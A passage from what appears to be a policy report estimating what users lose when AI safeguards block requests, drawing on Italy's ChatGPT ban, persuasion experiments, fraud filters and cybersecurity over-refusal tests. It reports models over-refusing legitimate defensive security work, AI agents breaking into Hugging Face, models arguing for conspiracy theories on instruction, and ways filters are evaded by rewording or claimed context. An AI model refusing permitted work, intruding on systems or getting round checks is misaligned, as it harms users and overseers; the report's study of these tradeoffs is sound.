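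Developers may lose much less in ordinary work. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a Harvard paper which found that merge rates barely changed when the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 moved developers to an older model. This is compatible with METR's finding, because METR's task rewarded every improvement in the program's speed, so a better model could keep making gains. In most software jobs, developers also have to agree on what to build and wait for colleagues to review it, and a better model does little to speed that up. How much users lose from a fallback probably depends on how hard the flagged request is, and security work includes some very hard ones.

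### Larger amounts of code, but few more finished products

The same bottleneck could make the gains from AI smaller than the coding trials suggest. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026, using about 300 million records of coding, project tracking and meetings. They compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all.

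After companies adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant increase in the tasks and projects that companies marked as finished, and their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. They attribute the gap to code review, because reviews took longer and a larger share of the code needed revision.

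If the time needed to review code limits how much software gets finished, a restriction that reduced the amount of code by 10% might reduce the amount of finished software by much less. A company might even lose nothing at first if its reviewers already had more code waiting than they could handle.

This argument has limits. The study can't rule out an increase of up to 12%, which would be a large gain for a whole company. It measures the effect of a company adopting a tool, and some of the company's engineers may hardly have used it. It also counts only finished work, so it misses the benefit to a programmer who does the same work in less time and goes home early, though a survey about giving up AI might capture that. Companies could also turn more of the extra code into finished software by hiring more reviewers or improving their testing.

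The study covers professional software teams, so it offers little evidence about writing. An email to a landlord usually has no reviewer, so if AI halves the time it takes to write one, the sender keeps all the time saved.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy provides direct evidence of what happens when people lose access. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. The order was unexpected and prompted by privacy concerns, not by events in the Italian economy, so researchers could compare Italians with similar people in neighbouring countries before and after the ban.

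*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early study, examined over 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Its results suggested that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT and then recovered.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reaches a very different conclusion. It covers more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and compares four working days before the ban with four after it. It found no significant change in the overall output of Italian users. On a typical day about 23% of users did some productive work on the site, and the results rule out a fall of more than about 4% in that share.

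The ban's effects varied by experience and task. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day in the first two working days of the ban. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code whose errors they could not spot, or may have distracted them. Across all users, the chance of closing an issue, which usually means fixing a reported problem, fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 1.4%. So the ban may have hindered routine repairs even though total output held up.

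The ban was easy to get around. In the days after it began, Google searches jumped for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, jumped too. Other AI tools were still available, including GitHub Copilot, which many programmers preferred for code. The study therefore measures the effect of losing one chatbot on people who had good alternatives. People could lose more if every major developer adopted the same restriction.

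Programmers could use these workarounds more easily than many office workers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that public companies often bar employees from using VPNs on their networks, while many open-source programmers are self-employed or work for small firms with fewer rules. They compared Italian companies by how much ChatGPT could help with their work, and matched them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the shares of the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse. Smaller and newer companies suffered more, perhaps because ChatGPT had given them cheap access to skills that larger rivals had in-house.

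The 9% is too large to be the value of the lost work, since one month without a chatbot could hardly destroy that much of a company's long-term value. The shares did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which suggests that investors feared further regulation. The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant change.

The later, published version of this research, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), is more useful for judging the loss of help with writing and analysis. It compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. During the ban, the analysts in Italy used less AI, according to tools that detect AI-written text, and issued fewer earnings forecasts. Forecasts also became less accurate. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports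 looked AI-assisted, as one would expect if the ban was the cause.

Italy's ban came in early 2023, only a few months after ChatGPT's launch, when it was far less capable than today's models and people had not yet arranged their work around it. By late 2025, some of the developers METR approached were unwilling to do half their tasks without AI, even when paid. A ban today would probably disrupt coding much more than Italy's did.

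### From total value to value lost

Consumer surplus is a ceiling on what users could lose from a restriction, because it measures what they would lose if every AI tool disappeared. A restriction that blocks some requests takes only part of it:

Annual loss = total value × share of uses blocked × share of a blocked use's value that is lost × relative value of blocked uses

The last term is the value of a blocked use divided by the value of an average one. Suppose the total value is $100 billion a year, a restriction blocks 2% of uses, and each blocked user loses only half the value because they can finish the job some other way. If the blocked uses are of average value, the last term is 1 and the loss is $100 billion × 0.02 × 0.5 × 1, or $1 billion a year.

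The result is very sensitive to the other three terms. The table applies the formula to the $183 billion estimate for the United States in July 2026:

| Share of uses blocked | Share of value lost | Relative value of blocked uses | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1 | $1.8 billion |
| 2% | 10% | 1 | $370 million |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1 | $180 million |
| 2% | 50% | 4 | $7.3 billion |

If a restriction blocked 2% of all AI uses and users lost half the value of those uses, it would cost them about twice the $893 million in AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI, even if it prevented all of those losses. If it blocked 0.2% of uses instead, it would have to prevent about a fifth of the losses to break even. A phishing filter that wrongly blocked 2% of writing for work, and nothing else, would block about 0.2% of uses, since such writing is about 11% of ChatGPT messages.

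Blocked uses could easily be worth more than average. The users who refused $500 value AI at least four times as much as the mean user, so if a filter mostly affected people like them, the relative value of a blocked use could approach 4. These users may well make more requests than others, which would reduce the value of each one. But filters tend to affect particular groups because they react to what a request looks like. For example, security specialists' requests look like hackers' requests, and these specialists use AI for technical help, which is associated with a higher valuation.

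Frequent or unpredictable refusals can also lead people to give up help that the restriction would have allowed. Someone who is refused once a year will hardly notice, but someone whose job triggers the filter every day may have to stop using the tool for that job. A company that can't predict when a coding agent will stop may not use it for anything urgent.

The help lost when a request is blocked is often easy to replace. A shopkeeper whose chatbot won't write a reminder to customers can write it himself in five minutes. For writing, users may therefore lose well under half of the help's value. The share is likely to be higher when a long coding task stops partway through, because the user has to work out what the agent has already done before continuing.

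The ceiling applies only to users. Consumer surplus leaves out the gains to AI companies, most of what employers gain from their workers' use of AI, and everything that other people gain. If a programmer blocked from using AI fails to fix a security flaw, most of the harm will fall on the people whose data leaks, who may never have used the chatbot. Persuasive writing can also benefit others, such as when a health campaign convinces people to get vaccinated. Total losses to society could therefore exceed the figures in the table, or be smaller if the extra code and text that AI produces is worth little to anyone.

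### How to measure the loss

METR suggests improving surveys by taking away respondents' AI access for a month with some probability. People would then have a reason to answer truthfully, since they might actually lose access. METR would also survey employers, who receive much of the benefit. These changes would give a better estimate of the total benefit, but they still would not show how much people would lose from a particular restriction.

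A developer could run an experiment to measure what people lose when a restriction blocks their requests. When a filter flagged a request as possible everyday misuse, the system could randomly block it or let it through. Researchers could then compare how long the two groups took to finish the job and how good the results were. The developer could not responsibly do this with requests that might help someone build a weapon. But letting through some extra requests flagged for phishing for a few weeks would probably do little harm, particularly if investigators watched the accounts involved.

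The loss from a restriction is much easier to detect among flagged requests than among all users. A common rule of thumb is that each group in an experiment needs about 16 × (s/d)² members, where d is the difference to be detected and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. Suppose s is as large as the average result. If a restriction blocks 2% of uses and halves their value, the average over all uses falls by 1%, and each group would need about 160,000 members. Among the flagged requests alone, the average falls by 50%, and each group would need only 64. In practice, researchers would want more than that, to study emails, code and other kinds of work separately.

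Researchers would also have to find out what people did after a refusal, because a chatbot's own records don't show whether a user gave up or finished the job with a competitor's model. A short follow-up survey might be enough for emails. For code, researchers could check, with permission, whether the programmer ever completed the change, how long after the refusal, and whether it passed review.

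## Whether harmful persuasion can be separated from useful persuasion

The loss to honest users also depends on how often a filter wrongly flags their requests as harmful. Such errors are especially likely with persuasive writing, because most of it is ordinary. People ask chatbots for cover letters, sales pitches, fundraising appeals, letters to a politician and leaflets that encourage parents to vaccinate their children. Some want help talking a relative out of a false belief.

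Useful kinds of persuasive writing often have a dishonest counterpart that takes the same skill. A fake investment offer resembles a sales pitch, and a covert influence campaign resembles advocacy. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions reports that state-linked actors have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. Their cover letters presumably resembled good ones from honest applicants.

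### How well AI persuades

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text chat with an AI or a human who argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

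The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Speed seems to explain the gap. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones.

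The fourth experiment is the closest to both fundraising and fraud, because it involved real money. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that formerly raised money for Save the Children, or, in the control group, with an AI about an unrelated topic. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The researchers had told Claude to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. A thief collecting for a fake charity could give the same sort of facts, but an experiment with a £1 bonus can't show how readily people would give up their savings.

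The effects of these conversations faded within months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. When people in the donation experiment received a new bonus after about four and a half months, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave. Fading makes political persuasion less dangerous, since a campaign usually needs voters to stay persuaded until election day. It helps less against fraud, because a scammer only needs the victim to believe him until the payment goes through.

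Open persuasion can also work much better than covert persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Those shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question.

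Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. This doesn't show that deception is weak, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, which may not have happened often, while a scammer can bring it up himself.

These numbers may not apply to email. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, but most phishing emails are single messages. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects in studies have not carried over to the real world. If he is right, restricting persuasive writing would prevent less harm and take less from honest persuaders than the experiments imply.

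### Correcting false beliefs and spreading them

The best-known evidence that AI persuasion can do good concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

The journal *Science* has since issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening criteria in the manuscript did not match those in the published analysis. The researchers say a reanalysis upholds their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

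New experiments by the same team support the main result. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans in total. In one, average belief in a conspiracy theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale after a conversation about it, but by only 1.4 points after a conversation about something else. A single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. In the other experiment, the usual conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points, and one without evidence or reasoned argument reduced it by only 3.8. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that the method also worked on theories about recent events, such as the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, for which much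 less evidence was available.

The same method can spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a theory they were unsure about, and then told an AI to argue either for it or against it. Three of their experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing against | Change in belief when arguing for |
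|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.6 points |
| Standard | −12.9 points | +11.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 points | +4.6 points |

GPT-4o's standard safeguards made almost no difference, but one added instruction reduced the harmful effect by about 62% and the useful effect by about 15%. That gives a Targetedness Ratio of roughly 4, if changes in belief are a fair measure of harm and benefit. The true ratio could be much higher, because the 15% reduction was small enough to be due to chance.

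Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also tested four newer models, this time telling them they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always argued for the theory as instructed. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory, so belief in it fell by 14 points on average. A developer can therefore build a capable model that is much harder to use for this kind of harm.

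This is the strongest evidence that harmful and useful persuasion can be separated, but it has two limits. Even with the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o could still mislead people by choosing true facts selectively. And a fact-check rated only 2% of the theories as true, so the experiments give little evidence of how the instruction would affect someone with an unlikely but true story, such as a whistleblower.

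### The line between persuasion and manipulation

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. It can also bypass their reasoning without any false statement, for example by rushing them into a decision. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) reflect a similar idea by forbidding the use of its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities.

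This distinction is morally sensible, but a chatbot often can't apply it to a request for text, because judging whether a message deceives requires knowing whether it is true. The conspiracy experiments went well because the facts were public and the model had access to many of them. A model has no such information about whether a user really runs a charity, owns the flat he is advertising or worked at the company named on his CV.

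It is also hard to tell from the text whether a message bypasses reasoning. A filter that looked for deadlines, fear and appeals to pity, which are common in scams, could flag shops announcing that a sale ends tonight, health campaigns describing what measles does to children, and charities telling sad stories. It could also miss fraudulent messages that are calm and factual.

A model can distinguish harmful persuasion from useful persuasion when the request itself contains a known falsehood or states a bad purpose. For example, if someone asks for an email that will frighten an old woman into paying before she can call her son, the model can recognise manipulation without knowing anything else.

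### One email from a charity or a thief

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write this:

> Dear Margaret,
>
> Last week's floods drove 400 families in our county from their homes. £20 gives one of them a warm place to sleep tonight. Please help if you can: [link]
>
> Thank you,
> Anna, Riverside Flood Relief

A real charity called Riverside Flood Relief might send an email asking for donations for 400 families affected by floods, using its own address and a link to its donation page. A thief could send the same words from an address that looks similar, with a link to a page he controls. The floods and the families are real in both cases, but the thief lies about who is asking and where the money goes.

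The thief can leave the link blank when he makes the request and add it later, so his request can be identical to the charity's. A filter that sees only the request has to treat the two alike. If it blocks half of the thieves who write this way, it also blocks half of the charities. If a block also takes away the same proportion of what each group wanted, the Targetedness Ratio is 1, and blocking is worthwhile only if such requests do more harm than good overall. A more accurate classifier would not help, because the request doesn't contain the information that would distinguish the thief from the charity.

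Not every thief is so careful. Let w be the share of fraudulent requests that give themselves away, and suppose that the rest look just like honest ones. A perfect filter would catch all of the first kind without blocking anyone honest. To catch any of the rest, it would have to block the same share f of honest requests. The total share of misuse it catches is then

t = w + (1 − w) × f

If 40% of thieves reveal their intent in their requests, a filter can catch 40% of the fraud without blocking any honest appeals. To catch 70%, it would have to block half of all honest appeals. The favourable case earlier in this report, in which a filter catches 80% of phishing and blocks 0.2% of honest requests, is possible only if about 80% of phishers reveal their intent. That share would probably fall once criminals learned which requests the filter refuses.

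A thief might reveal himself by asking the chatbot to imitate a bank's address, pasting in a link with a misspelt company name, or asking how to get past a spam filter. His other requests may also be evidence if he writes as Riverside Flood Relief in the morning and as four other charities in the afternoon, although a freelance fundraiser might do the same. An AI agent that also builds the donation page and sends the emails has access to much more evidence than a chatbot that only writes the text. With such a chatbot, email providers and banks have to check the sender and the link.

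### Bans on political content

Restricting a whole subject avoids the need to judge each message, but it can also block harmless requests. Anderljung and Hazell give an early example from 2023, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

According to Futurism, OpenAI has restricted the use of its tools for political campaigning since at least 2023, when it also said it was working on a classifier to detect political use. Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI said it would not allow applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more about how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. The Mozilla Foundation then tested the rule with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription and produced personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes.

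The ban is still in force. OpenAI confirmed it in an update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* on 20 October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. The latest version of its usage policies took effect on 20 November. Under OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, users may not create or distribute campaign messages at scale, tailor them to groups of voters, or build chatbots that talk to the public for a campaign. They may brainstorm slogans, draft a speech for a person to deliver, and write internal memos.

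This rule treats honest and dishonest campaigning the same way. It forbids a truthful mass email, even if a human checks every message, but allows a speech that makes the same argument. Its advantage is that scale is often visible. A request for 500 versions of a letter for different kinds of voter is easy to recognise, although a request for one letter doesn't show how many people will receive it. OpenAI says the limits are meant to give society more time to adapt, which is similar to Toner's argument for temporary restrictions.

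The ban probably hurts small campaigns the most, because they have fewer staff to write to voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running an uphill race in West Virginia, who used AI chatbots to text voters despite disliking AI. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. OpenAI forbids this use, so campaigns that do it presumably use other companies' models or break its rules. If they can easily switch models, the ban does little to hinder them or protect voters. It could also hurt advocacy groups, since *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations can change political behaviour as well as opinions.

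Google went further in 2024, when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about elections and sent people to Google Search instead. Gemini was still declining many political questions in early 2025, but its current rule is less clear. A ban on a subject is easy to enforce, but it blocks a first-time voter's question along with a propagandist's. The voter loses little if a search gives the answer in seconds, but more if she wanted help comparing two parties' tax plans. By contrast, OpenAI now provides voting information and live election results in ChatGPT.

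Neither company seems to have published how many legitimate requests its rule blocked or how much harmful persuasion it prevented. The two bans therefore show that a developer can restrict political content, but not whether preventing the harm justifies blocking legitimate requests.

### Evidence that would support a filter

To show that a filter for persuasive fraud blocks few enough honest requests, a developer would first have to test it on honest writing that it is likely to block, such as real fundraising appeals, sales emails and payment reminders. At the lower estimate of the Value Ratio, a filter that catches 80% of misuse breaks even if it wrongly blocks about 0.4% of legitimate requests. If the filter blocked none of 750 randomly chosen honest requests, the developer could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.4%. That is a small test, but the developer would need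 to repeat it for each kind of writing, because a filter with a low average rate could still block most charity appeals.

A fair sample of fraudulent requests is harder to find. Banned accounts are a poor source because they include only the criminals the developer caught. Scam emails that victims or email providers have reported would be a better starting point. Anderljung and Hazell mention that a developer could keep a database of what its model writes and match it to text found elsewhere. With such a database, the developer could trace reported scams back to the original requests and check how many the filter would have flagged.

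This would give a rough estimate of w, the share of fraudsters whose requests reveal their intent. A filter could be worth building if w were 80%, but if it were 20%, no filter that sees only the request could catch much more than a fifth of the fraud without blocking many honest users. The method would miss scams that criminals had rewritten, and storing everything people write with a chatbot would reduce their privacy. The developer would also have to repeat the test with newly reported scams some months after introducing the filter, to find out whether criminals had learned to ask for the same emails in more innocent words.

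## How often legitimate coding and security requests are blocked

Requests about computer security contain technical terms, so a filter can recognise them more easily than a fraudulent email. But those terms don't reveal what the user wants to do. A defender studying a virus and a criminal improving one may both ask how it survives a restart. A filter that looks for dangerous subjects will therefore often block people whose job is to fight attacks.

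### How researchers test for over-refusal

Researchers usually send a model requests that they know are legitimate and count how many it refuses. XSTest and OR-Bench, two early tests of this kind, used harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Refusal rates in such tests are usually far higher than in ordinary traffic, because researchers pick requests that are likely to be refused. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's coding requests concern attacks, and it refuses 30% of those and 0.1% of the rest. A test of only the attack-related requests would give a refusal rate of 30%, while the rate for all coding requests would be about 0.4%. A security team needs the 30% figure, but anyone estimating the safeguard's total burden on users needs the 0.4% figure.

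Most refusal tests record only a model's first answer. In real use, a person can reword a refused request, so these tests overstate how much refusals hinder people. Tests that send requests straight to the model can also undercount blocked requests, because they bypass any separate safety classifier in the finished product. Developers can adjust a classifier without changing the model, so a test result may be out of date within weeks.

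### Student defenders in a hacking competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional hackers. All 2,390 requests were legitimate, because the students had permission to do the work. The models refused 12.2% of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

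The refusal rate varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. The two groups consist of different requests, so a student who writes "exploit" may be asking for something riskier, although Campbell and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in meaning. These words and any claim of permission also predicted refusals poorly, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A prediction based on the meaning of the whole request scored 0.83. The models seem to have refused requests for their general resemblance to attacks.

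The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or permission to do the work, compared with 11.6% of the rest. After the researchers removed these statements, the first rate fell to 13.7%. Part of that fall could be chance, because the researchers seem to have rewritten only requests that a model had already refused, and a model may answer differently the second time even if the wording stays the same.

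Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models have learned that attackers often falsely claim to have permission. Giving a claim of permission little weight is reasonable, because anyone can type one, but treating it as a warning sign penalises honest users for giving context.

These percentages come from software that searches answers for phrases such as "I can't help". Campbell and colleagues call their rates upper bounds because, in a check of 200 answers, the software labelled 100 as refusals and human reviewers labelled 70. But the overall rate may be about right. The software and the reviewers agreed on 80% of the answers, which implies that about 35 of the software's 100 refusals were wrong and that it missed about 5 refusals among the other 100 answers. In the full set, the software labelled 291 answers as refusals and 2,099 as help. At the same error rates, about 294 answers in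 the full set would be true refusals, almost exactly the published number. The rates for particular tasks are less certain.

### Safe and risky requests about the same flaw

The competition contained no requests from attackers, so it can't show whether the refusals also stopped anything harmful. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, a test from November 2026, included both safe and risky requests. They took 430 known security flaws and gave an AI agent three separate jobs for each:

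1. Find and explain a flaw in the code.
2. Write a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real, for example by making the program crash.
3. Write an exploit that uses the flaw to do something unauthorised, such as taking control of the computer.

They counted every request for an explanation as safe and every request for an exploit as risky. Proofs of concept fall in between, so three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that would take less work to turn into an attack. The 157 with scores of 1 or 2 counted as safe, and the 273 with scores of 3 or 4 counted as risky. In total, there were 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. The line is debatable, since pairs of experts disagreed about whether a proof of concept was safe or risky about 18% of the time.

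Five of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, refused every risky request and between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. All five refused every proof of concept, including those that only crash a program.

The differences between these five models come from the 430 requests for explanations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused only 5 of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped with 37.6% of all safe requests, or about 221. All of those were explanations, so it must have refused nearly half of the 430. One of the two ordinary requests at the start of this report was of this kind, asking where the security flaw is in a piece of code.

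Astra caught 100% of risky requests and 28% of safe ones, so its Targetedness Ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was about 3.6. The ratio for Opus 5.5 was 1.6. Both ratios would be much higher in ordinary traffic, because most coding requests have nothing to do with security flaws and aren't blocked. The low ratios apply to requests near the boundary between safe and risky, which security professionals routinely make.

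Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, did worse than chance on proofs of concept, refusing 93.0% of the safer ones and 75.8% of the riskier ones. It also refused late, after processing an average of about 247,000 tokens (pieces of text). Late refusals waste honest users' time and may not prevent misuse. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra produced a working proof of concept or exploit before refusing.

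As in the student competition, context didn't reliably help. On a subset of 50 tasks, Saebo and colleagues added an explanation, such as that the user worked on a security team or was doing a lab assignment. Opus 5.5 then helped with 37.0% to 50.7% of safe requests, depending on the explanation, down from 53.4% without one. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive when given the lab assignment explanation, refusing 20.8% of risky requests, down from 54.5%. Making a model more responsive to stated reasons may therefore also help people who lie about their reasons.

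Of the closed models' refusals, 99.5% came from the company's filters rather than the model itself. This is fairly good news for honest users, because a company can adjust a filter much faster than it can train a new model. Some users whose requests were recorded as refused would also have received an answer, because the test stopped and recorded a refusal when Opus 5.5's filter passed a request to the less capable Opus 5. The 62% therefore measures how often people lose access to the stronger model. They go without any help less often than that.

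### The refusals at Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company tried to use frontier AI agents in its response. According to Saebo and colleagues, these agents refused to help with critical defensive work, and Hugging Face switched to open-weight models that it ran itself.

One incident isn't enough to tell how often this happens. But the delay from a refusal is probably most harmful when an attacker is already inside a system. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to cope because it specialises in open-weight models, while a hospital under attack might have nobody who could set one up. Attackers could also exploit over-refusal by trying to make a defender's AI tools refuse at a critical moment.

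### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

There is an unusually detailed public record of over-refusal by Claude Fable 5, a working product. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies could use. Fable 5 was open to everyone, with classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model.

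When a filter flags a request in Claude's apps, a less capable model, initially Opus 4.8, answers instead, which can lower the quality of the response. The user sees a notice. When a business connects its own software to Claude, Anthropic blocks flagged requests outright unless the business has set up a fallback, and a blocked request can stop the software from working.

Anthropic set these classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. Classifiers make mistakes on requests near the boundary between safe and harmful, so one set to block only harmful requests would miss some dangerous ones. Also blocking requests on the safe side of the boundary catches more of the dangerous ones, but it blocks harmless requests too. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls this extra range of blocked requests a safety margin and says that it was much larger for Fable 5 than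 for any earlier model.

In July, Anthropic published the rules that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to follow:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malicious software, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted people |
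| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents, studying malicious software | Allow, apart from errors within the safety margin |

Under these rules, when Fable 5 blocks a penetration tester's request, the block does not count as a false positive, because Anthropic intended it. But her work is legitimate, since a client hired her to do it, and the block harms her. A developer's count of false positives may therefore leave out some of the people harmed most.

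The list also excludes fraud and scams from the cybersecurity classifiers, apart from phishing that delivers malicious software, though separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects. As with Astra, programmers are interrupted mostly to protect against serious cyberattacks, not everyday scams.

### Three percentages from the launch

On the day of release, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It described this as early data, and the figure can't have reflected much ordinary use by then. The figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks.

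A much smaller figure, 0.03% of traffic, is Anthropic's estimate for one additional safeguard, against the use of Fable 5 to develop other frontier AI models (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It doesn't cover cybersecurity or biology. At first, Anthropic didn't tell users when this safeguard weakened the model's answers. After strong criticism, it apologised and made the safeguard visible.

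Anthropic's statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a conflict between openness and precision. It says that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it to learn how to get around it, while a hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives. The company decided that hiding the safeguard had been the wrong tradeoff. People outside the company also can't count a hidden safeguard's mistakes, because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the safeguard caused it.

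The third figure, which AI Catalog attributes to The Decoder, is that the filters block about 9% of all requests. This number may come from a test whose questions are very different from ordinary requests. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

The same article also reports results from other outside testers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Fable 5 fell back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. These rates differ more than tenfold, although all the testers examined the same product at about the same time.

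Whether a request is blocked depends on the type of question as well as the subject. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test, tested Fable 5 on 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, and Fable 5 blocked 43. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but none of the 15 on computer security or the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

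The anonymous test and Vals AI results on security seem to contradict each other, likely because the exam questions covered concepts, while the security questions Vals AI used may have required practical work. The anonymous test also had only 15 security questions, so even if the true block rate for such questions were 18%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no blocks.

### The suspension in June

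On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

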